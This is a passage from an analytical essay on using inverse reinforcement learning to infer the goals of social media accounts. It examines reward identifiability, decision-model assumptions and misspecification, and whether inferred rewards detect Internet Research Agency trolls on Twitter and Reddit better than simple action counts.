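Neither paper discusses what this implies, but it follows from the equations. The difference between the rewards for tweeting and doing nothing is $u_{\text{tweet}} - u_{\text{nothing}}$ in every state. A large weight on being reshared therefore raises the reward for every action after a reshare by the same amount, including doing nothing. The weight measures how much the account likes being reshared, not how it likes to respond. In the example, an additive reward would make the difference between the rewards for posting and silence the same in R and N, but reproducing the 80% and 40% requires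 those differences to be 1.79 apart. No additive reward can do this, including the two-feature reward in the last section.

An additive reward can produce different behaviour in different states only if an action has different effects in those states. The table shows the weights that would fit exactly if the account still posted at the same rates and only the chance of a reshare after posting in R changed.

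| Chance of a reshare after posting in R | Weight on being reshared | Weight on posting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.5 | −1.6 |
| 0.40 | 18.8 | −4.0 |
| 0.30 | no solution | no solution |
| 0.25 | −40.9 | 6.8 |

The same behaviour could come from an account that loves reshares and dislikes posting, or from one that loves posting and hates reshares. A 100-step log would contain about 16 posts in R, so an estimate of 0.4 or 0.25 could easily occur by chance when the true value is 0.3. The additive formula singles out one reward in most cases, but it does so by assuming that the account likes posting equally in all states. If the account enjoys responding to attention, this assumption is false and the weights misrepresent the account's preferences.

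### What the Twitter code may have done

It isn't clear whether the published Twitter results follow the additive formula. Alger's function takes a table with one row of features per state, multiplies it by the weights and returns one reward per state. To get rewards for state-action pairs, a researcher would have to adapt it, perhaps by treating each pair as a state. If the rows held the papers' features, the rewards would be additive. But the library's simplest example gives every state its own feature, which lets each reward vary independently. The library alone doesn't show which arrangement either team used.

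Under Luceri and colleagues' formula, the reward for resharing when nobody has responded equals the weight on resharing, because every other feature is zero. Yet they report that trolls and other users differ significantly in the weight but not in the reward, using the same statistical test for both. If the tests covered the same accounts, the rewards can't have been additive. They standardised the rewards they displayed, but rescaling both groups together doesn't affect this test. Perhaps they estimated 12 free rewards and then found the weights that came closest to reproducing them.

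However, they found a "flat distribution" for doing nothing when nobody has responded. They attribute this to the pair not appearing in the data, but the additive formula would also give every account a reward of exactly zero for that pair. If the formula describes their results, the 12 rewards they used to detect trolls contain only five independent numbers per account.

The code also differs from the theory in how it computes long-run values. It computes them as if the account always took the best action, and makes the choices random only at the end. Cao and colleagues' formula assumes that the account expects to make random choices in future too, so it doesn't exactly describe the rewards that fit in this code. But the result about additive rewards still holds for the Twitter papers' model, because it requires only that being in R rather than N has a single long-run value, however the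 code computes it.

### Evidence that would narrow the set

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour because a policy reflects both the immediate reward from an action and the reward expected later. Researchers can separate the two if one changes while the reward function stays the same.

We could determine $v$ by observing someone with the same rewards and audience as the example account but no interest in the future. If $v = 0$ for the example account, this person would also post 80% and 40% of the time. If $v = 10$, they would post 40% and 10% of the time. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple test of whether two known discount factors are enough. The test is the same condition that makes a state-only reward unique, and the example passes it.

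On social media, however, nobody knows an account's discount factor. Geissler and Feuerriegel tried several and report that their conclusions held, but they were only changing their assumption about the same behaviour, not observing someone more or less patient. Each step is an event rather than a fixed length of time, so a busy account and a quiet one that are equally patient from day to day would have different discount factors. This is the kind of variation we need, but to use it we would have to know how patient the accounts were and that they wanted the same things.

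Deadlines could also help tell rewards apart. A campaign account may have no use for reshares after election day, so if it posts only to get them, it should post less as the day approaches, while someone who likes posting would carry on. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a deadline can identify a reward that stays the same over time, if we know what the account gets at the end and its actions have varied enough effects. But the method needs many histories that end in the same way, and each account has only one. The effect can also be very brief. In the example with $v = 10$, an account that has just been reshared posts 40% of the time at the last step but 78% at the step before.

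Researchers could study several accounts with different audiences instead of one account in different conditions, provided that the accounts share a reward. That assumption might be plausible for employees of a troll farm who follow the same instructions and have the same quotas. But researchers often use these methods to find out whether accounts share a reward, so assuming that they do would be circular.

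Rolland and colleagues prove that even data from an unlimited number of accounts can't determine the reward if the state includes something that develops independently of the account's actions, such as the news cycle. An account's reward might be higher on days with big news, but since the account can't cause those days, its behaviour doesn't reveal this. Adding news to the model would help to explain why posts and reshares rise together, but it would also add this ambiguity. The ambiguity does little harm to predictions as long as the account still can't affect the news. Rolland and colleagues show more generally that observing accounts in two environments can be enough to predict behaviour in a third, even if the reward remains uncertain.

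Another option is to prefer simple rewards. As Shehab and colleagues point out, someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Their methods choose a reward that fits the behaviour and either changes as few times as possible or uses as few features as possible. This is reasonable if we have independent reasons to think the account's goals are stable or few. Otherwise, the result mostly shows which explanation is simplest. A propaganda worker may have a posting quota, a manager to impress and a personal interest in arguing, and a method that favours simple rewards will tend to miss some of these motives.

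The most realistic source of evidence is a change in how other people react. Suppose Twitter suspends the partner who has been resharing the example account's posts, so that posting no longer makes a reshare more likely (the last row of the table of three motives). If the account then posts 60% of the time after a reshare, $v$ must be about 5.4, and we can predict that the account will post 20% of the time when nobody has responded. If it posts 40% of the time in that case instead, no constant reward fits and one of the assumptions is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove the general result that, for two sufficiently different environments, at most one reward fits the behaviour in both, up to a constant.

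More reshares alone wouldn't make the conditions sufficiently different. If the chance of a reshare rose from 0.3 to 0.5 after posting and from 0.1 to 0.3 after silence, posting would still add 0.2. The example account would behave exactly as before whatever the value of $v$, so we would learn nothing new about $v$. A small change in the effect of posting would help little. If the chance of a reshare after posting fell from 0.3 to 0.28, the account would still post 80% and 40% of the time with $v = 0$, and 77% and 35% with $v = 10$. Telling even these two values of $v$ apart with reasonable confidence would take about 1,000 steps before the change and 1,000 after it.

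Rolland and colleagues warn that tiny errors in the transition probabilities can change the result of their test. Two noisy estimates of the same audience will almost always differ slightly, so the test may suggest that the data determine the reward when they don't.

Platforms sometimes make large changes, such as redesigning feeds or suspending networks of accounts. Such a change could help identify an account's reward only if its owner noticed it and the account's goals stayed the same, which is doubtful if the suspended network was its own. The Twitter studies couldn't use such events anyway, because their transition probabilities average together the periods before and after.

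## What does the method assume about how people decide, and what if they decide otherwise?

As the last section showed, infinitely many rewards fit one policy. That set has one free number per state because the maximum entropy model assumes an exact rule for how an account turns its reward into actions. If real people decide differently, the account's true reward may not be in the set.

### Five assumptions

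The model assumes that the reward stays the same throughout the log and that the account discounts later rewards at the rate the researcher chose. It also assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value, by the same rule in every state. Finally, it assumes that the account knows how people tend to react and that its choice depends only on the present state.

| Assumption | How a real account might violate it |
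|---|---|
| Stable reward | An account posts jokes to build an audience, then starts campaigning a month before an election |
| Known discount factor | Someone starts an argument late at night and regrets it the next morning, so their patience isn't constant |
| Exponentially noisy choice | A scheduling tool publishes a post at 9:00 every day, whatever happened the day before |
| Correct expectations | A new user thinks any post might go viral, when hardly anyone ever reshares them |
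| No memory beyond the state | Someone posts out of habit for months after their audience has left |

Many accounts are automated. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that Twitter found over 50,000 automated accounts linked to Russia that tweeted about the 2016 US election. Under this method, an account that posts on a schedule seems to have an extremely strong preference for posting, because it never does anything else.

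Wrong expectations distort the reward in a more predictable way. Suppose an account's owner believes that posting raises the chance of a reshare by 0.5, when it really raises it by 0.2. A fairly weak wish for reshares is then enough to explain the posting. A researcher who knows how much the owner dislikes posting, but uses the true figure of 0.2, will overestimate the value of a reshare by a factor of 2.5. (Models of users who learn from feedback don't need to assume that expectations are right from the start.)

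When several people share an account, it can appear to respond to feedback even if none of them does. Suppose a day worker posts at 90% of steps and a night worker at 10%, and neither looks at reactions. As with the example account in the last two sections, the chance of a reshare at the next step is 0.3 after a post and 0.1 after silence. Reshares are therefore more common during the day, because the day worker posts more. Over equal numbers of day and night steps, the account posts 66% of the time after a reshare and 46% of the time when there was no reshare. The model would infer that attention encourages this account to post.

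Something like this may have happened at the Internet Research Agency, whose accounts Luceri and colleagues studied. Global Voices (2015) reported that its hundreds of employees together managed thousands of accounts. Former employees told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the office ran around the clock in 12-hour shifts. These reports don't show that one shift handed its accounts to the next, but a researcher can't assume that each account had a single author.

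### Wants and ways of deciding

Could we avoid these assumptions by learning how an account makes decisions from the same log? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't. They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*. If $p$ is the planner and $R$ the reward, the policy is

$$\pi = p(R)$$

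and an observer sees only $\pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

An account that always posts after a reshare and otherwise keeps quiet may want reshares and be good at getting them. It may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. It may like acting this way and not care what follows. Or it may hate being reshared and always choose the action that serves its wishes worst.

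An account that wants attention and plans well behaves the same in every environment as one that wants to avoid attention and always picks the worst way to do so. We therefore could not find out which kind an account is by observing it in more environments. This is a deeper problem than the one in the last section, where a change in the audience could narrow down the reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so any such program needs only a little more code to produce the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But "the agent wants whatever it does" and "the agent wants nothing and follows this rule" each add only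 a few lines to that description, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner.

They also argue that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture supported by examples. The whole argument also assumes a programming language in which basic operations like reversing a sign are short. That seems fair, since someone could design a language to make any explanation look simple.

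Some explanations are still more believable than others. We can dismiss the idea that a user hates attention but always chooses the action that attracts the most of it, because people who make bad decisions are rarely so consistent. We know this from our experience of people rather than from the activity log.

### Which errors matter

Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how people decide, and no such assumption will be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a mostly accurate assumption gives a mostly accurate reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the assumption are harmless. By their strictest definition, an error is harmless if the inferred reward ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward.

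For maximum entropy models, the only kind of error that passes this test is misjudging how random the account's choices are overall. As the last section showed, that affects only the scale of the rewards. But the error has to be the same in every state, which rules out someone who replies carefully to critics and posts carelessly the rest of the time.

Another common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, also assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely, but it calculates each action's value as if the account would choose perfectly from then on. The code library behind the Twitter studies computes values in roughly this way. This model tolerates a wider range of mistakes. If the best action in each state is the most common one, and the account takes every action at least occasionally, the inferred reward has the right best actions whatever the exact pattern of mistakes, though it may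 still rank other policies incorrectly. A model that assumes the account always acts optimally tolerates no mistakes.

With any of the three models, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead to a wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the reward isn't guaranteed to be nearly right even when these are nearly right, although Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022 that it presumably would be. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

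The sponsor in the last section, who paid for reshares and charged for them in advance, shows why. The payments and charges cancel only if the account's discount factor is 0.9. If it is really 0.85, a payment of 10 is worth only 8.5 in advance, less than the charge of 9. With payments of 10,000 instead of 10, the mismatch would outweigh everything else the account cares about. A researcher who assumes 0.9 can't tell from the log whether the reward contains such payments.

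But the damage depends on how extreme a reward the researcher picks. As before, $v$ is how much better off the example account is after a reshare than when nobody has responded, and any $v$ fits its log. Suppose the researcher infers a reward assuming a discount factor of 0.9, then uses it to predict behaviour with the correct discount factor.

| Reward picked | Correct discount factor | Predicted posting (after a reshare, no response) |
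|---|---|---|
| v = 10 | 0.9 | 80%, 40% |
| v = 10 | 0.85 | 78%, 37% |
| v = 100 | 0.85 | 58%, 19% |
| v = 10 | 0.3 | 54%, 16% |

A small error matters little when $v$ is 10. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, so one extreme pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. The last row is more worrying for social media, because nobody knows the discount factor to within 0.05.

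They also prove that a slightly wrong estimate of the policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. An account that posts 51% of the time and one that posts 49% of the time are almost impossible to tell apart, but their preferences may be opposite. This error matters less if the preferences are weak, since neither account then cares much whether it posts.

### What weaker assumptions can support

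Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that we can infer preferences from data if we add a few minimal assumptions about what people want and how they decide. They call these "normative assumptions". People already judge each other's motives, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

For the example account, one such assumption lets us conclude that it wants reshares, though we still don't know its exact reward. Its immediate reward for posting minus that for silence is $1.386 - 0.18v$ after a reshare and $-0.405 - 0.18v$ when nobody has responded. Suppose we keep the model of choice and add only that posting is a chore, so that both differences are negative. Then $v$ must be more than 7.7. Whether the account posts or stays silent, its immediate reward is at least 6.6 higher after a reshare than when nobody has responded. The added assumption is explicit, so a critic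 can dispute whether posting really is a chore for this person.

Restricting the possible rewards can also make some errors harmless. Skalse and Abate note that if an agent gets a reward from only one kind of transition, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. However, the restriction has to be true, and few people want only one thing.

### Commenters with limited attention

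*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* instead assumes that people make one-off choices, which need no discount factor, and that getting information takes effort. People receive an imperfect signal of a video's popularity and choose the response with the highest expected utility given that signal. They pay closer attention only if it would improve their choices enough to justify the effort.

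The method treats a group, such as everyone who comments on gaming videos, as one person. A video's state is whether it had more than 10,000 views a day after publication. The group's action, measured a day later, combines few or many comments (the cut-off is 100) with negative, neutral or positive ratings, giving six possible actions. Ratings count as positive if likes exceed dislikes by more than 25, negative if dislikes exceed likes by more than 25, and neutral otherwise.

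Hoiles and colleagues then applied a *revealed-preference test*, which asks whether any utility function $u$ could explain the data. One condition is that no group could gain by replacing an action with another:

$$\sum_x p(x \mid a)\,\big[u(x,a) - u(x,b)\big] \ge 0$$

for every pair of actions $a$ and $b$, where $p(x \mid a)$ is the share of videos with response $a$ that had popularity $x$. The other condition is that groups couldn't increase their total utility by exchanging ways of paying attention, for example if gaming commenters watched for popularity as closely as news commenters do, and vice versa.

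The data covered over nine million users and about 140,000 videos from 25,000 channels, published between 2007 and 2015. Ten of YouTube's 18 categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed the test. Only two passed when Hoiles and colleagues required the cost of attention to follow Shannon's measure of information, the usual choice in economics. When they dropped attention costs, all 18 passed.

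These passes are hard to interpret. As published, the conditions can't fail, because assigning the same utility to every video and response satisfies all of them. Since eight categories did fail, the analysis must have excluded such utilities, and the number of passes may depend on how it did so. The margins were also narrow. The failing pairs of categories needed an average adjustment of about 0.1% of the size of the utilities to pass, and the passing pairs had an average margin of 0.7%.

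Hoiles and colleagues report that the utilities predicted commenting with 83% accuracy. They fitted utilities to 80% of the data and made 18 predictions about the rest, one for popular and one for unpopular videos in each of nine categories. They tried to predict the response that most strongly indicated a video's popularity, which need not be the most common response. The model correctly predicted many or few comments in 15 cases, but guessing that popular videos get many comments and unpopular ones get few would have been right in 16.

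On the full scale of six actions, the model was exactly right in five cases and within two steps in 15. Random guesses would be within two steps in about 12 cases. Leaving out attention costs raised the mean squared error from 2.45 to 3.85, which is some evidence that including them helps.

They also conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But in their data, the number of comments grows in proportion to the number of views to the power of 0.88, so a video with 100,000 views gets about 42% fewer comments *per view* than one with 1,000. Popular videos attract more comments because more people see them, and each viewer may well be less inclined to comment. The utility describes the group as a whole, and possibly no individual user has the preference it implies.

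### An employee with a quota

Marat Burkhard, who spent two months at the Internet Research Agency, told RFE/RL that he earned 45,000 rubles a month for writing 135 comments per 12-hour shift, or one every five minutes and 20 seconds. He thought that no real people read them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes an applicant who had to write four blog posts a day and copied text from Wikipedia because "nobody upstairs reads our posts". Burkhard worked on the forums of Russian towns, so his routine may not match that of the accounts in the Twitter studies.

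Suppose an employee like this runs an account with the same audience as the example account. To meet the quota, the employee posts at 90% of steps and never looks at the reactions. If we start with all rewards at zero and adjust them as before, we get these values:

| | Posting | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| After a reshare | 1.27 | −0.85 |
| No response | 0.85 | −1.27 |

The estimated reward for posting is high, as we would expect, but it is higher after a reshare than when nobody has responded, even though the employee treats the two situations identically. That difference comes entirely from the starting values. If the researcher instead lets the reward depend only on the state, being reshared is worth 12.2 more than not being reshared, and an employee who ignores feedback appears desperate for attention. Assuming that posting is a chore would lead to the same mistake, because it leaves out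 the fact that the employee is paid to post.

The high reward for posting is correct in one sense, because the agency did pay people to post. But it describes a rule that a manager set, and the employee's own goal was usually something else. Burkhard said most of his colleagues were young people who wanted money, though a few were "fanatics" who kept arguing about politics over lunch. Time describes another former employee, Vitaly Bespalov, who took the job because it paid well above the usual starting salary in his field, and who posted what his bosses told him to.

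The agency's goals were also different. According to The Moscow Times (2017), an employee told the Russian news outlet RBC that the orders were to "uncover and highlight existing problems" in the United States. The Senate committee says that Russian campaigns post at high volume to overwhelm their audience. If so, the quota served the agency's purpose even when nobody liked or reshared a particular comment. A researcher could not infer that purpose from a log of reactions to one account.

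The agency may also have responded to feedback even if its employees didn't. Spyscape's *Inside Russia's Notorious 'Internet Research Agency' Troll Farm*, a secondary account, describes managers as "obsessed" with page views and clicks. If managers changed their instructions every few weeks based on what attracted readers, an account's behaviour would adapt to its audience slowly, and a model of step-by-step reactions would not represent the decisions behind those changes.

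Trolls wrote some of the feedback on each other's posts as part of their job. Spyscape reports that one employee, Lyudmila Savchuk, had to write 150 to 200 comments per shift on other trolls' posts. Burkhard worked in a team of three in which one person played a "villain" who criticised the government so that the other two could answer. A text classifier would label the villain's comments as opposition, and someone modelling the villain's account might infer that its owner enjoyed attacking the authorities.

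Roles like these may have been common on Twitter too. *Troll Factories* (Linvill and Warren, 2020) sorted the agency's Twitter accounts into five types, including "right troll", "left troll" and "news feed". Accounts of the same type behaved consistently, but the types differed in their daily habits and in how they responded to outside events. The inferred reward for a "left troll" may therefore describe the role the agency assigned to the account. If the agency began to pay for reshares instead of posts, the employee would start to watch the audience and the inferred reward would change, even though the employee still wanted a salary and the agency still wanted the same political effects.

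## Do inferred rewards distinguish kinds of accounts better than counting does?

An inferred reward could help detect troll accounts even if it isn't what the account's owner wants. If troll-farm employees follow the same instructions, inverse reinforcement learning may infer similar rewards for their accounts. A detector could then use those rewards to find the accounts, whether the rewards reflect a salary, a role or a political goal. Detection is therefore an easier test for the method than explanation. But the rewards still have to work better than a much simpler input to the detector, counts of how often each account takes each action in each state.

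There is good reason to doubt that inferred rewards distinguish kinds of accounts better than counts do. The method computes a reward from the same activity log as the counts, so the reward can't contain any information about the account that a full set of counts lacks. It could still help by presenting that information more conveniently or by reducing the effect of chance in a short history. With a long history that advantage may vanish, since one reward that always fits is the logarithm of the empirical policy.

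### Russian accounts on Twitter

Luceri and colleagues believe they were the first to classify accounts by their inferred rewards. For each of 342 trolls and 1,981 other users, they inferred 12 rewards, one for each pair of state and action, and used these as inputs to standard classifiers. Because other users outnumbered trolls, they divided the other users into five groups and compared the trolls with one group at a time. They trained each classifier on nine tenths of the accounts and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every account.

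The best classifier, AdaBoost, combines hundreds of simple rules and reached an AUC of 89.1%. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen troll a higher score than a randomly chosen other user, so guessing would get 50%. With a fixed cut-off, AdaBoost correctly classified 79.5% of trolls and 83.2% of other users.

Luceri and colleagues call this classifier "conservative" because it is better at recognizing ordinary users than at catching trolls. But it still wrongly flags one ordinary user in six. At these rates, it would flag about 272 of the 342 trolls and 333 of the 1,981 other users, so most of the accounts it flagged would not be trolls.

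The 89.1% is also the highest of 16 results, one for each combination of eight classifiers and two versions of inverse reinforcement learning. The others ranged from 74.1% to 86.7%. Choosing the best of 16 on the same accounts makes the result look somewhat better than it would be on new accounts. The version that uses a neural network to compute the reward did worse with six of the eight classifiers, which is unsurprising with so few states.

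The rewards of the two groups differed significantly for nine of the 12 pairs. In every state, trolls had a higher average reward for posting an original tweet. When Luceri and colleagues broke the rewards down into weights, trolls had larger weights on tweeting and resharing, and other users had a larger weight on being reshared. They concluded that trolls spread their content regardless of feedback, while other users may care more about what people think of them.

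A higher reward for tweeting in every state doesn't show that trolls ignore feedback. Suppose one account tweets 90% of the time after a reshare and 60% of the time otherwise, and another tweets 50% of the time in both cases. The first account tweets more in both cases, but it is also the one that responds to feedback. To find out whether trolls ignore feedback, we need to know how much their behaviour changes between states, which the empirical policy shows directly. The weight on being reshared is even weaker evidence, because a small change in the audience can reverse its sign.

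### The missing comparison

Luceri and colleagues compared their method only with clickstream clustering, which had failed to separate trolls from other users. The clustering used only the accounts' own actions and had no labels. Their method used rewards that also depend on other people's reactions, and it trained AdaBoost on accounts already labeled as trolls or not. Either difference could explain the improvement, even if inferring rewards added nothing.

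The paper reports no test of the same classifier on plain frequencies. Such a test would be easy to run, because the 12 state-action pairs that have rewards also have counts. Without it, the 89.1% shows that the log contains evidence about who is a troll, but not that inferring rewards helped to extract it.

Ezzeddine and colleagues came closer to running the missing test, using the same 342 trolls and 1,981 users. They cut each account's sequence of state-action pairs into windows and trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order, to tell whether each window came from a troll. An account's "troll score" is the share of its windows that the network classifies as a troll's. Without inferring rewards, this method reached an AUC of 90.5% and an accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 89.1% and 83.0% for inferred rewards.

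The real difference in AUC may be larger. Ezzeddine and colleagues chose the cut-off for the troll score that gave the best AUC, which makes sense only if they computed the AUC after applying the cut-off. In that case, the AUC is the average of the share of trolls classified correctly and the share of other users classified correctly. The same average for Luceri and colleagues' classifier is 81.4%. But the network may have had an unfair advantage, because it could have learned to recognise particular accounts if windows from one account appeared in both the training and the test data.

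An LSTM is much more complicated than counting, but a very simple count, how often an account did "nothing", might explain much of its performance. We can estimate this for each group because Ezzeddine and colleagues report how many 50-step windows they obtained from full sequences and from sequences containing only the accounts' own actions.

| | Steps | Own actions | Share of steps with "nothing" |
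|---|---|---|---|
| Trolls | 3.2 million | 0.4 million | 88% |
| Other users | 5.1 million | 4.7 million | 8% |

These are totals, so a few very popular trolls may dominate the first row. Even so, anyone could guess the source of a random window quite well by checking whether it is mostly "nothing". This probably explains much of the network's AUC of about 99% on single windows, which Ezzeddine and colleagues call "surprisingly high". When they gave the network only the accounts' own actions, its AUC fell to about 82%, which they take as a sign that trolls may react to feedback differently.

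But "nothing" mostly marks unanswered responses. Judging by the figures, trolls received about seven unanswered responses for every action they took, and other users received about one for every 11 actions. The trolls may have been much more popular. The data may also have captured more of the responses to them, since the collection of ordinary users' tweets began from election keywords and could easily have missed replies and reshares on other subjects. Neither explanation involves a difference in how the two groups react to feedback.

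The same imbalance probably affected the rewards. AdaBoost relied most on the reward for doing nothing after a reply or mention. Luceri and colleagues' classifier may therefore have detected differences in how much response accounts received, which the inferred rewards made look like differences in what the accounts wanted.

### Habits in different Reddit communities

Yuan and colleagues asked whether Reddit users who talk about different things still behave alike, rather than trying to find trolls. They studied 662 users with 5.9 million interactions between 2015 and 2021. They assigned each user to a "home" subreddit, the one where the user commented most, and chose the 15 subreddits with the most home users.

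They inferred a reward for each user, derived a policy from it and then compared the policies. Their measure of the distance between users $u$ and $u'$ is

$$D(u,u') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \Big[ w_u(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u^s \,\|\, \pi_{u'}^s\big) + w_{u'}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{u'}^s \,\|\, \pi_u^s\big) \Big]$$

where $\pi_u^s$ is the set of probabilities with which user $u$ takes each action in state $s$, and $w_u(s)$ is the share of steps the user spends there. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_a \pi_u(a \mid s)\log\big[\pi_u(a \mid s)/\pi_{u'}(a \mid s)\big]$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The weights stop rare situations from dominating the result. For accounts A and B in the first section, which post at 80% and 20% of steps after a reshare and the reverse after no reaction, the distance is 0.83.

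The formula leaves out the reward, which is sensible because users with identical policies can get different inferred rewards. But it means that the study's findings are about habits. Yuan and colleagues could have used empirical policies instead, and with histories this long, most of these would have been precise. A probability of exactly zero can make the divergence infinite. Inferred policies never give an action zero probability, but adding a small number to every count in the empirical policies would solve the same problem.

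Grouping users with similar policies produced five types:

| Type | Users | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Thread Creators | 25 | open new threads and seldom join existing ones |
| Root Only | 114 | comment on opening posts and rarely reply to other comments |
| Root Favored | 263 | mostly comment on opening posts, with occasional replies |
| Balanced | 136 | mix both, with slightly more replies |
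| Disagreers | 124 | often post disagreeing replies, especially after disagreement |

Yuan and colleagues chose five types as a compromise between two statistics, one of which pointed to two types and the other to ten, the largest number they tried. The types are therefore a convenient way to divide up a range of behaviour, and there may be no sharp boundaries between them.

Disagreers were common in communities about politics and news, but r/memes, r/NoFap, r/teenagers and r/Minecraft had none. The pro-Trump forum r/The_Donald had only five among its 45 users. Yuan and colleagues read 100 comments there and found that much of the content was abusive but that users mostly agreed about whom to attack, which measuring hostility alone would not have shown.

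Yuan and colleagues also write that there is a class of users "whose purpose seems to be to disagree with others". The policies don't support this, because a person who reads political news and replies only when something seems wrong will post many disagreeing replies, but their purpose may be to correct mistakes, defend a party or pass the time.

The types may not be very stable either. Yuan and colleagues found no significant overall pattern in how users' behaviour changed from year to year, though they suggest that Disagreers varied more than Thread Creators. Their measure divides the spread of a user's yearly changes by the average change. If a user's behaviour drifts one way and then back, the average is close to zero and the result is very large, so it is a poor measure of consistency.

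r/soccer and r/leagueoflegends, a forum for a competitive video game, have almost no subjects in common, with a topic distance of 0.944, where 1 means no overlap. But their users behave similarly, and users whose posts kept closest to the subject of their home forum tended to behave most like football fans. In most pairs of subreddits with a significant result, people with similar interests also behaved similarly, but in this pair, people who behaved more alike shared fewer interests.

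Yuan and colleagues suggest that sports and e-sports attract people with similar characteristics. That is plausible, but both forums might also organise discussion around matches, which would encourage similar behaviour in anyone. The statistical test also overstates the strength of the evidence. It compares nearly 2,000 pairs of users, but only about 90 people make up those pairs. The pairs aren't independent, because one unusual person affects more than 40 of them.

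Conversely, users of r/AsianMasculinity and r/aznidentity discussed many of the same topics but behaved quite differently. These comparisons show that studying behaviour provides information that studying topics alone does not, but they don't test whether inferring rewards from that behaviour provides any more.

### State-linked accounts on Reddit

Schneider and colleagues ran that test. They compared 99 Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency with ordinary users from a pool of 11,965, and represented each account in four ways. Three were policies, obtained by counting, by inverse reinforcement learning and by GAIL, the imitation method that doesn't infer a reward. The fourth used a language model to summarise the text of the account's posts, and left out its behaviour.

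In each run, the researchers paired every state-linked account with an ordinary one that had a similarly long history, because length alone might otherwise distinguish the two groups. They trained classifiers on two thirds of the roughly 198 accounts and tested them on the remaining third, rotating so that each third was used for testing. They repeated the process 25 times with new ordinary users but the same 99 state-linked accounts.

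Their measure of success is the macro-F1 score. For trolls, the F1 score combines the share of flagged accounts that are really trolls with the share of trolls that the classifier flags, and it is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for ordinary users. These are the results for a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees:

| | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | Full history |
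|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 88.9% | 90.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Counting | 91.4% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 89.6% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Text | 74.2% | 82.2% | 89.7% | 91.2% |

Behaviour clearly separates state-linked accounts from ordinary users. Even three steps are enough to classify most accounts correctly, while text is much less accurate until more of it is available. Schneider and colleagues found that state-linked accounts often began by opening several threads in quick succession, whereas ordinary users more often began by replying in existing discussions.

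The inferred reward has no visible advantage over counting. In a sample of 198 accounts, one percentage point is about two accounts, so with full histories, inverse reinforcement learning does worse than counting by about one account and GAIL does better by about two. These differences could easily disappear with another set of trolls.

The three-step result is more striking because it goes against the theoretical argument for inferring a policy. Schneider and colleagues describe counting as "memorization of observed behavior" and expect the other two methods to capture the underlying process, which should help most when data are scarce. But with three steps, counting was ahead by 2.5 points, or about five accounts. This may be because three steps can fill at most three of the 12 rows in an account's policy table, and the classifier can use the empty rows, which mark situations the account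 was never in. Inverse reinforcement learning fills those rows with guesses, which may hide this information.

Counting also performed better on corrupted data. When Schneider and colleagues replaced 10% of each account's steps with random ones, counting fell to 93.4%, GAIL to 91.4% and inverse reinforcement learning to 89.9%. The order was the same at 40%. They used only the empirical policy for a further test on simulated accounts that a troll had taken over from an ordinary user, because it had been the most stable.

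An even simpler method did about as well at ten steps. BLOC writes an account's history as a string of symbols for time gaps and three kinds of action: opening a thread, commenting on an opening post and replying to a comment. Counting how often each symbol appeared scored 89.8%, against 89.6% for inverse reinforcement learning. This method doesn't use states, labels for agreement or a model of how other people react.

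BLOC can also be used to test directly whether the order of events matters. Counting pairs of neighbouring symbols, which records some of the order, gave 89.8% again, and counting runs of three gave 89.6%. A method that relied entirely on order, by looking for long sequences shared by two accounts, reached only 62.4%. For these accounts, at ten steps, knowing what an account did and how long it waited was enough. Order might matter more for subtler distinctions or longer histories.

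The ten-step figures above need some caution because they come from the supplement, which doesn't match the main text. The supplement gives averages of about 90% for the policy methods and 82% for text. In the main text, all three policy methods reach at least 92.4% "by n=10-20", and text reaches 87.1%. Perhaps the main text describes results at 20 steps. If both sources describe the same experiment, counting got worse between three steps (91.4%) and ten (89.5%), which would be odd. The mismatch doesn't affect the comparison with BLOC, since both of those figures come from the supplement.

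### How much the scores depend on the setup

Counting did about as well as inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL, and it needs no tuning. Schneider and colleagues tried 162 combinations of settings for inverse reinforcement learning and 36 for GAIL, using classification scores to guide their choice. With a random forest, inverse reinforcement learning scored between 83.3% and 94.2% depending on the settings, a much wider range than the gaps between methods in the table. If the tuning used the same 99 accounts as the final test, the scores for both tuned methods are too high.

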